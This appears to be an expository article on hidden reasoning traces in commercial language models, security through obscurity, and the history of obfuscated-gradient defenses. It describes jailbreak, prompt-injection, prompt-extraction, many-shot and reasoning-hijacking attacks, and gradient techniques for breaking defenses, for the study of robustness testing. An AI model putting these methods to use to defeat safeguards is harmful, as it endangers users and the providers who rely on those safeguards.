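# Hidden reasoning traces and security through obscurity in tests of language model robustness

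## What do AI providers hide, and what can an attacker still see?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working, usually called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is ordinary text that the model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to such models over the internet, but they show customers only a short summary of the trace, or nothing.

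People who try to make a model misbehave can learn from its reasoning trace why an attempt failed and what to change. When the provider hides the trace, a model may look robust in a test only because the testers had too little information to find its weaknesses. Engineers use the term "security through obscurity" for protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works or what it is doing.

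### One request, from question to answer

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into two stages. In the reasoning stage, the model generates a trace r from the user's input x and the part of the trace it has already written, so r has probability p(r | x). In the response stage, it generates the answer y from the input and the finished trace, with probability p(y | x, r). Two runs on the same question can therefore end differently if their traces differ. Traces also vary widely in length. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and generating them accounts for most of a model's inference-time compute, the computation it uses to handle a request.

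*Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, includes an example program that asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The program sends the question through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software call another. The model, running on the provider's servers, works through Euclid's algorithm in its trace, dividing and keeping the remainder until it reaches 21. It then writes an answer containing that number.

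A provider can send the program the full reasoning trace with its wrong turns, a summary of the trace, or only the answer. At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic's recent models omit the reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary. The main benefit the company mentions is speed, because the server skips the reasoning text and starts sending the answer sooner.

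A model may pause to call a tool, such as a weather service, and need its earlier reasoning trace to continue when the result arrives. OpenAI can keep the trace on its own servers in the meantime. Otherwise, the provider encrypts the trace and sends it to the customer's software as an encrypted reasoning block, which the software returns unchanged with the next request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement, which it calls "thought signatures". Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found a flaw that let them read many such blocks. Their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, gives three purposes for the design: it keeps the trace confidential, lets the provider reject a trace that a customer has altered to steer the model, and spares the provider the cost of storage.

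In late 2026 a developer who uses the three companies' APIs receives the following.

| Provider | By default | On request | Encrypted block | Sign of the trace's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 5 and later) | Answer, with an empty field where the trace would be | Summary | With every trace | Billed output tokens, which include the trace |
| OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Answer | Summary, in some cases only after the customer's organization has verified its identity | When OpenAI does not store the conversation | Exact count of reasoning tokens |
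| Google (Gemini 2.5 and 3 series) | Answer | Summary, if the model reasoned enough to produce one | With every trace | Exact count of thought tokens |

All three companies charge for the whole hidden trace, so a customer can tell at least roughly how long it was. Two refusals with identical wording may follow traces of 80 and 8,000 tokens, and the bill will show the difference. On several of its newest models, Anthropic may also refuse a request that tries to get the reasoning repeated in the answer, and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". An attacker who pays for access can therefore see a little more than the answer, though not the trace itself.

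### How the trace disappeared from view

Providers began hiding reasoning traces with o1, which OpenAI announced on September 12, 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI gave monitoring as its main reason. Its staff might one day want to read traces for signs that a model was manipulating a user. This requires candid traces, so OpenAI would not train the model to make its trace comply with policy or suit users' preferences. Without that training, a trace may contain text that the company would not want users to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and said it was teaching the model to include useful ideas from the trace in the answer. It also showed users a summary of the trace. API customers could not see the reasoning tokens but still paid for them, which the developer Simon Willison described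 as frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

Anthropic at first took the opposite course, announcing in *Claude's extended thinking* (February 24, 2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would show its raw trace. The company argued that this made answers easier for users to check, and noted that its own researchers had used contradictions between a model's trace and its answer to spot possible deception. It also listed drawbacks, including that malicious users might study the visible reasoning "to build better strategies to jailbreak Claude". Anthropic called the feature a research preview. In rare cases, when a trace strayed into subjects such as dangerous weapons or cyberattacks, it encrypted the passage and told the user that the rest was unavailable.

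The preview lasted one generation. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* states that the API returned a summary for the Claude 4 models, and AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* adds that the full text came only in encrypted form. Today no setting returns the raw trace. Anthropic justifies this by saying that summaries preserve the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", where "misuse" could mean copying as easily as jailbreaks.

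Google withdrew its raw reasoning traces in two steps. It first removed them from its API but left them in AI Studio, its browser tool for developers. In May 2025, as Google's *Gemini API I/O updates* explains, it added summaries to the API and replaced the raw traces in AI Studio with the same summaries. Developers protested the second step in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. They had used the traces to find out why a prompt failed, and an attacker would use them for much the same purpose. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the summary was "purely cosmetic", since the model still reasoned in full and the summary came afterwards. He added that few users of the consumer app would ever read the raw text, but that developers had a good case for getting it back. He gave only product reasons and did not mention attackers.

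Open-weight models are the large exception, because their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines and read whatever it generates. Examples include DeepSeek R1, the Qwen3 series and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises companies that build on these models to use the raw trace for analysis and safety research but not to show it to end users. According to Wu and colleagues, xAI's Grok, a commercial API, also exposed its traces in mid-2025.

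### What hiding is for

Hiding traces most clearly serves to protect a model against copying. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts methods that use chains of thought among the most urgent forms of distillation. A trace gives the copier the steps as well as the result. The Forum also worries that a copy may reproduce a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The quality of the copy depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect, so a provider benefits from reducing the supply even if some traces leak. OpenAI also discards an encrypted block if a customer moves it to another organization or to a less capable model, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers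 debugging blind* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gave the commercial reason for hiding traces and suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI may have noticed how incoherent the raw text was.

Hiding traces also serves a separate aim, keeping unsafe text from users, and it does so directly because text that nobody sees cannot inform or upset anyone. In its gpt-oss advice, OpenAI notes that a trace may contain harmful material even when the answer does not, and that it may repeat instructions the company running the service meant to keep private. In OpenAI's own products, a summarizing model reviews the trace and blocks harmful content before a user sees it.

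Wanting to leave the reasoning trace untrained is a weaker reason to hide it than OpenAI's 2024 post suggests. Anthropic also left the trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of its character training, which gives the model its tone, but still published the trace. As a result, users saw a more detached voice and some half-formed reasoning. A provider can evidently leave a trace untrained and still publish it, if it is willing to let users read such text.

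The remaining aim of hiding traces is to deny help to attackers. This is the aim relevant to robustness, and providers have said the least about it. OpenAI did not name it among its reasons in 2024. Anthropic raised it as a possibility but gave no measurements. Panfilov and colleagues list helping attackers as a risk of open traces, which could reveal how a model's refusals work. It is hard to guess from first principles how much traces help an attacker, partly because a trace can be a poor guide to what drives the model. Anthropic reported that its models very often based decisions on factors their traces did not discuss. It raised this as a problem for people who monitor traces for safety, but the same problem should affect attackers who read them.

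Hiding reasoning traces can also work against copying but fail against jailbreaks. If it reduces the number of traces that reach competitors by 99%, it prevents most copying, but the remaining 1% may be enough for an attacker who needs only one working jailbreak.

### Attacks, and what the attacker knows

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. Wu and colleagues test the simplest kind, a harmful request with no disguise. In prompt injection, a third party places instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for a user, and the model may follow them instead of the user's. Google's *Gemini 2.5* calls this indirect prompt injection when the instructions are in data that the model retrieves. In prompt extraction, the attacker tries to obtain confidential text that a company has put before the conversation,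 such as its internal guidelines or a secret key.

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals the attacker achieves. These two measures can differ greatly. Anthropic reported in 2025 that new safeguards stopped 88% of prompt injections against Claude's computer-use feature, up from 74%, so the attack success rate fell from 26% to 12%. If, for example, an attacker had ten independent tries at the same goal, each with a 12% chance, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. A success rate therefore means little without the query budget, the number of requests an attacker can send before the provider steps in or the money runs out.

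The budget is one part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Panfilov and colleagues assume an ordinary API customer who has no inside help, cannot observe the provider's servers and does not have the weights. They distinguish between an attacker who works on traces from his own requests and one who has obtained other people's encrypted blocks. A defense may hold against either one and fail against the other, so every claim of robustness depends on a threat model, even if it is unstated. Wu and colleagues argue that earlier work on reasoning and robustness assumed, without saying so, that the attacker cannot see the trace.

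Three levels of access matter most for hidden traces. With answer-only access, the attacker sees only the final answer. Customers of the large APIs are close to this level, but they also see summaries and token counts. With trace access, the attacker can also read the full reasoning trace, as anyone could with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and therefore its gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all of this. At any level, the attack may be adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defense it is meant to defeat, or it may be a stock attack from earlier work. An attacker who knows that a provider hides its traces can adapt to that without ever seeing one.

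The two-stage model allows a sharper statement of what hiding can do. Let s(x) be the probability that input x gets the attacker what he wants. Then

s(x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · P(success | x, r),

which is to say: take every trace the model might write, multiply its probability by the chance of success after that trace, and add up the results. Whether the attacker gets to read r appears nowhere in the formula. If a provider stops displaying traces and changes nothing else, every s(x) stays as it was, provided that success depends on the answer or on some action the model takes.

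Hiding the trace can sometimes change which inputs succeed. If a secret key appears only in the trace, hiding the trace turns a successful attack into a failure. Encrypting the trace also rules out some inputs completely, because an attacker can no longer send back a trace he has rewritten, although a provider could make a readable trace tamper-proof in the same way. And a company that hides its traces may train its models differently from one that shows them. Otherwise, hiding the trace can affect only the number of requests an attacker needs to find an x with a high s(x). That could still be real protection if the attacker's query budget is small enough. So when a model with a hidden trace withstands an attack, one has to ask whether hiding the trace changed which inputs succeed or only how hard they are to find.

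## What were obfuscated gradients, and why did they mislead researchers?

Researchers working on image classifiers faced the same question in 2018. Designers of new defenses reported that their models withstood strong attacks, but most of these defenses had only made the successful inputs harder to find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced the error to the gradients that the attacks relied on. The episode is the obvious precedent for hidden reasoning traces, although traces and gradients help an attacker in different ways.

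### How an attack follows the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. With images, researchers usually limit the change to each pixel to a small amount ε, so that a person sees no difference. A common limit is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels.

To find such a change, the attacker needs a loss function L(θ, x, y). This is a number that grows as the model, with weights θ, becomes less confident that image x belongs to its true class y. The gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL, gives for every pixel the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The simplest attack moves every pixel once, by the full ε, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps instead:

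xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and "sign" reduces each entry of the gradient to +1, 0 or −1. The projection Π moves any pixel beyond the limit back to it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave researchers good reason to trust this attack. For each of five images they started it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who used only gradients would do much better. They then built the attack into training, a method called adversarial training, which looks for the weights that solve

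min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is any allowed change and E is the average over the training images. The inner part is the attack, and the outer part teaches the model to classify the attacked images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, their model still classified 46% of images correctly under attack.

The conjecture was about attackers who follow gradients, and the experiments behind it used networks whose gradients were useful to such attackers. Later designers added components that made the gradients useless to an attacker, but still tested their networks with the same attack.

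Let R be the share of test images that no allowed change can push into a wrong class. A test cannot measure R directly, so it measures A, the share of images for which a particular attack found no such change. A is never smaller than R, because no attack can succeed on the images counted in R and an attack may miss adversarial examples for the others. A defense can therefore raise A by removing adversarial examples, which also raises R, or by making the attack's search fail, which leaves R unchanged. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that when a defense masks gradients, attacks can fail even though the space of adversarial inputs may not have shrunk. Random sampling cannot replace a good attack, because it can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of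 revealing a failure.

### Three ways to break a gradient, and the answers to them

Athalye and colleagues say a defense has obfuscated gradients when its design necessarily leaves attackers without a useful gradient, whether or not the designer intended it. They found three causes and developed or adapted a technique to counter each.

A gradient is "shattered" when it does not exist or is wrong, for instance because the defense rounds numbers or its arithmetic is unstable. Many defenses of this type put a cleaning step g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so the whole system computes f(g(x)) for an image x. The cleaning must leave the image recognizable, so g(x) ≈ x. Attackers can therefore use a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. They run the real defense forward, including g, but replace g with a similar smooth function when they work backward to compute the gradient.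 The simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has derivative 1. They then use the gradient of f at the cleaned image g(x) as an estimate of the whole system's gradient at x.

Suppose a classifier labels pictures with only two pixels. It computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.55 and answers "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when it is negative. For the picture x = (0.47, 0.37), s = 0.02, so the answer is "cat". An attacker may move each pixel by at most 0.03 and takes steps of 0.015. The gradient of the score is (2, −1), so the attacker can lower the score by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. One step changes the picture to (0.455, 0.385), where s = −0.025 and the answer is "dog".

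Now the designer rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. The classifier receives (0.5, 0.4), the score is 0.05, and the answer is still "cat". After a tiny change, the pixel at 0.47 still rounds to 0.5, so the gradient of the whole system is (0, 0). Projected gradient descent therefore never moves from its starting point, and a tester who starts from the original picture will record that picture as safe.

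If the attacker treats the rounding as the identity on the backward pass, he gets the gradient (2, −1) again. His first step, to (0.455, 0.385), doesn't change the score, because those values still round to (0.5, 0.4). His second step, to (0.44, 0.40), rounds to (0.4, 0.4), which lowers the score to −0.15 and changes the answer to "dog". Neither pixel has moved more than 0.03. The defense added one step to the attack.

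He could also have found the direction without a gradient, by submitting pictures and reading the scores. If he raises and lowers the first pixel by 0.05, it rounds to 0.5 and 0.4, and the two scores differ by 0.2. Dividing that difference by the distance of 0.1 gives a slope of 2. The same test on the second pixel gives −1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a realistic version of the rounding defense, in which the system compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. JPEG compression involves rounding but barely alters the picture, so the identity works as a replacement there too. An attacker can exploit such defenses because they must change the picture little enough for the classifier to keep working.

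Stochastic gradients come from randomness. A defense may, for example, resize each picture to a random size and pad it with a blank border before classifying it. A gradient that the attacker computes for one random draw is of little use for the next. Expectation over transformation solves this by averaging. If t is a random transformation from a known distribution T, then

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x)).

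In practice, the attacker samples several transformations, computes a gradient for each and uses the average to choose the next step. The attacker needs to know the distribution of transformations but not which one the defense will draw. Against one defense that switches off neurons at random, Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples per step gave a useful direction.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense repeats a computation many times, feeding each result into the next round. The gradient is then a product with one factor per round. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 multiply to more than 600 million. In a real network, the gradient soon stops pointing in a useful direction.

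The remedy is reparameterization. Suppose g is a long loop that moves an input toward the nearest natural-looking image. The attacker writes x = h(z), where h is a smooth function that produces only images g would leave unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then drop the loop from the calculation and search over z using only the gradient of f(h(z)).

### Nine defenses from one conference

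Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. They included papers that argued for robustness against white-box attackers but excluded two that offered mathematical proofs, which left nine. They tested each defense under its designers' own threat model, so it faced only the kinds of attack it was meant to withstand. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

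| Defense | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | Shattered, in part stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images that lie at unusual distances from their neighbors | Shattered | – | 5% |
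| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and border at random | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more probable one | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the closest one a generative model finds | Vanishing or exploding | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
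| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked images | None | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on attacks against an earlier model | None | 16% | 15% |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because the tests differed. Input transformations and random resizing were tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while Defense-GAN was tested only on handwritten digits. Cascade adversarial training was tested against changes of just 0.015, a limit at which ordinary adversarial training kept accuracy above 70%.

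Several designers had considered stronger attacks and dismissed them. The designers of random resizing wrote that an attack on a larger set of random choices would be "computationally impossible", but an attack that averaged over random draws reduced their model's accuracy to zero. PixelDefend's designers ruled out attacks on the complete system because the gradients would vanish and the attacks would require too much computation. The designers of stochastic activation pruning tested it with a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. All of them took the difficulty of the attacks they knew as evidence that attacks in general would be difficult.

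Including the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality is slightly unfair, since its designers said they did not intend it as a defense. It failed against an attacker who did not know it existed. Athalye and colleagues made adversarial examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

Defense-GAN resisted attack best. Athalye and colleagues used reparameterization to find adversarial examples that a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged. The real defense searched imperfectly for the closest image, and its errors happened to make the examples harmless. A second attack, which used backward pass differentiable approximation, succeeded 45% of the time. The 55% in the table may therefore be partly luck, and a better attack could still lower it.

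Obfuscation could also make a model less robust. The designers of thermometer encoding had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training finds the model's real weaknesses. Here that attack was too weak, so the model learned to resist it and little else.

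### Five warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a tester suspect that the attack is flawed. Each is a comparison whose outcome is the reverse of what a working attack should produce.

1. A single-step attack beats an iterative one. More steps should give a stronger search, so the iterative attack has probably become stuck.
2. A black-box attack, which does not use the gradient, beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker could have run the black-box attack himself, so extra knowledge should never hurt him.
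3. An attack with no limit on distortion does not reach 100% success. With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. If 100,000 blind guesses do better than following the gradient, the gradient is not pointing anywhere useful.
5. A larger distortion limit does not raise the success rate. Every change that the smaller limit allows is also available under the larger one.

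Some of these signs had already appeared in the designers' own results. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its white-box test, but only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different model. An attack with no distortion limit caused Defense-GAN to make errors on at most 30% of images.

A warning sign shows that an attack is not working properly, but the defense may still have some value. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* that high white-box accuracy and fair black-box accuracy together point to a mixture of obfuscation and real improvement.

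The absence of warning signs proves even less. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that their list might not cover every case, but designers of randomized defenses began to conclude that their robustness was real if none of the five signs appeared. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. In one of their tests, on 100 classes of ImageNet, an adversarially trained network kept 50.94% accuracy under projected gradient descent without the noise and 60.60% with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise.

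The five signs can miss such a defense because they rely on comparisons between standard attacks. If the noise weakens all of those attacks about equally, they still rank in the expected order. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding expectation over transformation to the checks, but acknowledge that this may still miss some cases.

### From checklists to adaptive attacks

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues also contains a checklist, but they warn that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some useless defenses would pass every item, and some of the strongest would fail some. Above all, they require designers to mount adaptive attacks on their own finished defenses. Running existing attacks with default settings does not count, because other researchers tuned those attacks against other defenses.

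The guide assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues describe security through obscurity as its opposite. They let a designer keep something secret only if he can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. For example, a defense may keep the fresh random numbers it draws for each image secret if their distribution is public. It may not rely on the secrecy of a fixed random vector that it adds to every output, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the output he expected from the one he received.

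The practical checks mostly test the attack rather than the defense. A tester should double the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed. If the defense is random, the tester should fix the randomness to one value and confirm that the attack then works. The tester should also try at least one attack without gradients, and attack a similar model without the defense to confirm that the attack can succeed at all. These checks can take a lot of computation, and black-box attacks on images may need more than 100,000 queries. But Athalye and colleagues had argued that it makes no sense to limit the attacker's computing power artificially. A defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than an equally weak one that takes one second.

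Designers responded by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks. Nearly all did so by 2020, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen of the newer defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using existing techniques. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense, without checking whether it suited their own.

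One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, was designed to mask its gradients. In each layer it keeps the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch large parts of the network on or off. Its designers argued that this would stop gradient attacks, and they reported 13.1% accuracy without adversarial training and 50.0% with it. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which reduced accuracy to 0% and 0.16%, respectively. As with thermometer encoding, the masking had ruined the adversarial training used with it.

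A detector called The Odds are Odd failed in a subtler way. It adds noise to an image and flags the image if the classifier's scores shift unusually. Its designers tested it with expectation over transformation, the right tool for a random defense, and claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. This fixed the gradient, but their attack still had the wrong goal. It pushed the classifier toward extreme confidence in the wrong class, which the detector could pick up. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the scores resemble those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none of their attacks.

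Another of the thirteen, a classifier built from generative models, was so inconsistent that it could misclassify an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the model got it wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defense needs its own analysis. That conclusion is now dated, because AI agents can devise attacks themselves. *Claudini* (2026) reports that their white-box attacks on language models outperform more than 30 existing methods.

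### Testing practice since then

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty published defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The repeated cycle of breaking and repairing defenses also made checking for obfuscated gradients a normal part of a defense paper. *DRIFT* (2025), for example, proposes an image-filtering defense and attacks it with backward pass differentiable approximation and expectation over transformation. It also measures the size of the gradients and compares them with the slopes that small shifts of the input produce. Neither measurement would be enough alone. In the two-pixel example, the gradient and the slope for a shift of 0.01 are both zero, so they agree, and only the gradient's size reveals the problem.

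Adaptive attacks can reveal differences between defenses. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defenses that compress and reconstruct an image to remove an attacker's changes. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients but collapsed when the attacker substituted gradients from a smoother model. Two others, which reconstruct more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under the same treatment, which is evidence of some real robustness.

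Researchers still take shortcuts when checking for obfuscated gradients. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues that the detector's gradients are not obfuscated, partly on the ground that attacks crafted on other models did no better than white-box attacks. This shows only that one warning sign is absent, and the counterexample from Popovic and colleagues shows that such an absence is weak evidence. The study also gives other evidence that the gradients are informative, but it leaves the full adaptive test for later.

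Gradients can also fail by accident in undefended models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes models that read marks on ballots and are often so confident that their outputs reach exactly 1 and 0. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the gradient then comes out as zero, which leaves the standard attack without a direction to follow. A modified loss function restores the gradient.

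Some defenses now target attackers who have no gradients and must estimate them from the model's scores. The defense in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) shifts those estimates in a consistent wrong direction, which attackers can't average away as they can random noise. It held up against expectation over transformation and one other adaptive attack. Two attacks are a limited test, since the thirteen defenses of 2020 were broken even after their designers had tested them adaptively. Still, the defense illustrates that an attacker who depends on feedback can receive misleading feedback as well as too little.

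Adversarial training, which the 2018 attacks failed to break, became the basis of the field's measurable progress. RobustBench, a public ranking, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that its most robust CIFAR-10 model keeps 75.28% accuracy at a limit of 8/255, practically the same limit at which adversarial training kept 47% in 2018. The model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 99.5% for the best model without adversarial training. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the method also scales poorly to large models, and robustness to one type of change does not carry over to others. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes robustness to small changes as largely unsolved, even though this "toy" problem has a clear goal and a precise limit on the attacker,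 both of which are missing for attacks on language models.

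## Does the evidence that reasoning improves robustness depend on hidden traces?

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that o1-preview and o1-mini resisted many attacks better when they reasoned for longer, even without adversarial training against those attacks. Six months later, Wu and colleagues objected that this work assumed hidden reasoning traces, and that longer reasoning made models less robust once an attacker could read the traces. The two papers count different events as a successful attack, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

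### Longer reasoning in o1

Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning they requested from the model and changed nothing else about it. They also varied the attacker's resources, such as the length of the attack text or the number of attempts.

Most of the tasks had an unambiguous rule. In the arithmetic tasks, the prompt told the model to ignore any text between two tags and then solve a problem. The attacker controlled the text between the tags and tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In a browsing task, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page in which the attacker had planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED".

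Longer reasoning was a good defense on these tasks. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with made-up examples of the model doing what the attacker wants. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of them, its success rate on arithmetic fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. The success rate of the planted web instructions also fell to zero in most settings. The decline was not always steady. When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, the model had to find the correct answer first, and with very little reasoning it could not follow the attacker's pattern. The attack's success rate therefore rose with a bit more reasoning before it fell.

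Results for requests for harmful information were mixed. When the researchers combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, robustness rose almost steadily with more reasoning. But when they put the requests into the past tense and used the many-shot attack, up to 25% of attempts succeeded, compared with less than 5% for the original wording. More reasoning did not seem to help. An automated attacker that could rewrite the requests freely succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

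Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity for these failures. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which often left a question the model was allowed to answer. The grader still compared the answer with the original harmful request and counted the attack as a success. This explanation is plausible, and their sample answers support it, but it also makes the general claim harder to refute, because one can attribute almost any failure on a realistic request to an unclear policy.

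Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three middle levels hardly differed from one another (16.8, 15.6 and 15.9). Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

An attacker can also interfere with the length of the reasoning. One prompt that encouraged the model to think less made many-shot attacks more effective, especially against o1-mini. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases of median length, at every setting but the lowest, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. Other researchers later exploited long reasoning in an attack called Chain-of-Thought Hijacking. Fortune (2025) reported that its success rate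 rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to at least 80% with extended reasoning.

### What the attackers could see

Hiding the traces could have affected these results only if the attackers would otherwise have used the traces, and most of them would not have.

| Attacker | What it did | What it learned from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot text | Sent a fixed block of examples | Nothing |
| Known jailbreaks | Applied 35 published techniques | Nothing |
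| Planted web instructions | Added instructions to a page | Nothing |
| Adversarial images | Reused images that had fooled other models | Nothing |
| Automated attacker | Revised its text over up to 25 attempts | Descriptions of the model's behavior after each attempt |
| Human testers | Searched interactively for prompts that worked | The model's replies, but not its reasoning level |
| White-box attack | Optimized its input with gradients | Weights and sampled traces |

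The many-shot text, known jailbreaks, web instructions and images did not change in response to the model, so a visible trace would have made no difference to them. When they succeeded less often, the model's own behavior must have been the cause. In the formula for s(x), the probability that input x succeeds, more reasoning changes p(r | x), the distribution of traces the model writes. More reasoning can therefore lower s(x) for a fixed input, which hiding the trace cannot do.

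The scoring of the known jailbreaks strengthens this point. For each harmful request, Zaremba and colleagues averaged only the worst tenth of the model's responses. This imitates an attacker who already knows which of the 35 techniques work best on that request. A trace could not help this attacker choose better among the techniques, though it might help him invent a new one.

As with image classifiers, a model that resists fixed attacks may still fail against adaptive ones. The automated attacker and the human testers did adapt, so it matters whether they could see the trace. The automated attacker was a smaller reasoning model running in a loop. After each failure, it received "descriptions of the defender's behavior" and reasoned about what to try next. Zaremba and colleagues do not say whether those descriptions drew on the trace. They treated the target as a black box for this attack,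 which suggests that the descriptions did not. But they could read o1's traces, and printed several in an appendix, so they could have passed them to the attacker.

The human testers probably saw no traces either. The organizers hid the level of reasoning from them to keep the comparison fair, and the length of a full trace would have revealed it.

Longer reasoning also reduced the automated attacker's success on the arithmetic tasks, though the reduction might have been smaller if the attacker had read the traces. The white-box attack did use traces, and more reasoning still helped the model in nearly all of those tests, which is some evidence against this possibility.

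### Does the benefit hold for other models?

Wu and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including members of the DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. They controlled the length of the reasoning trace with a method called budget forcing. When the trace reaches a limit, the software ends it and prompts the model for its final answer. If the model starts to end the trace early, the software adds "Wait" and the model continues reasoning. The limits ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

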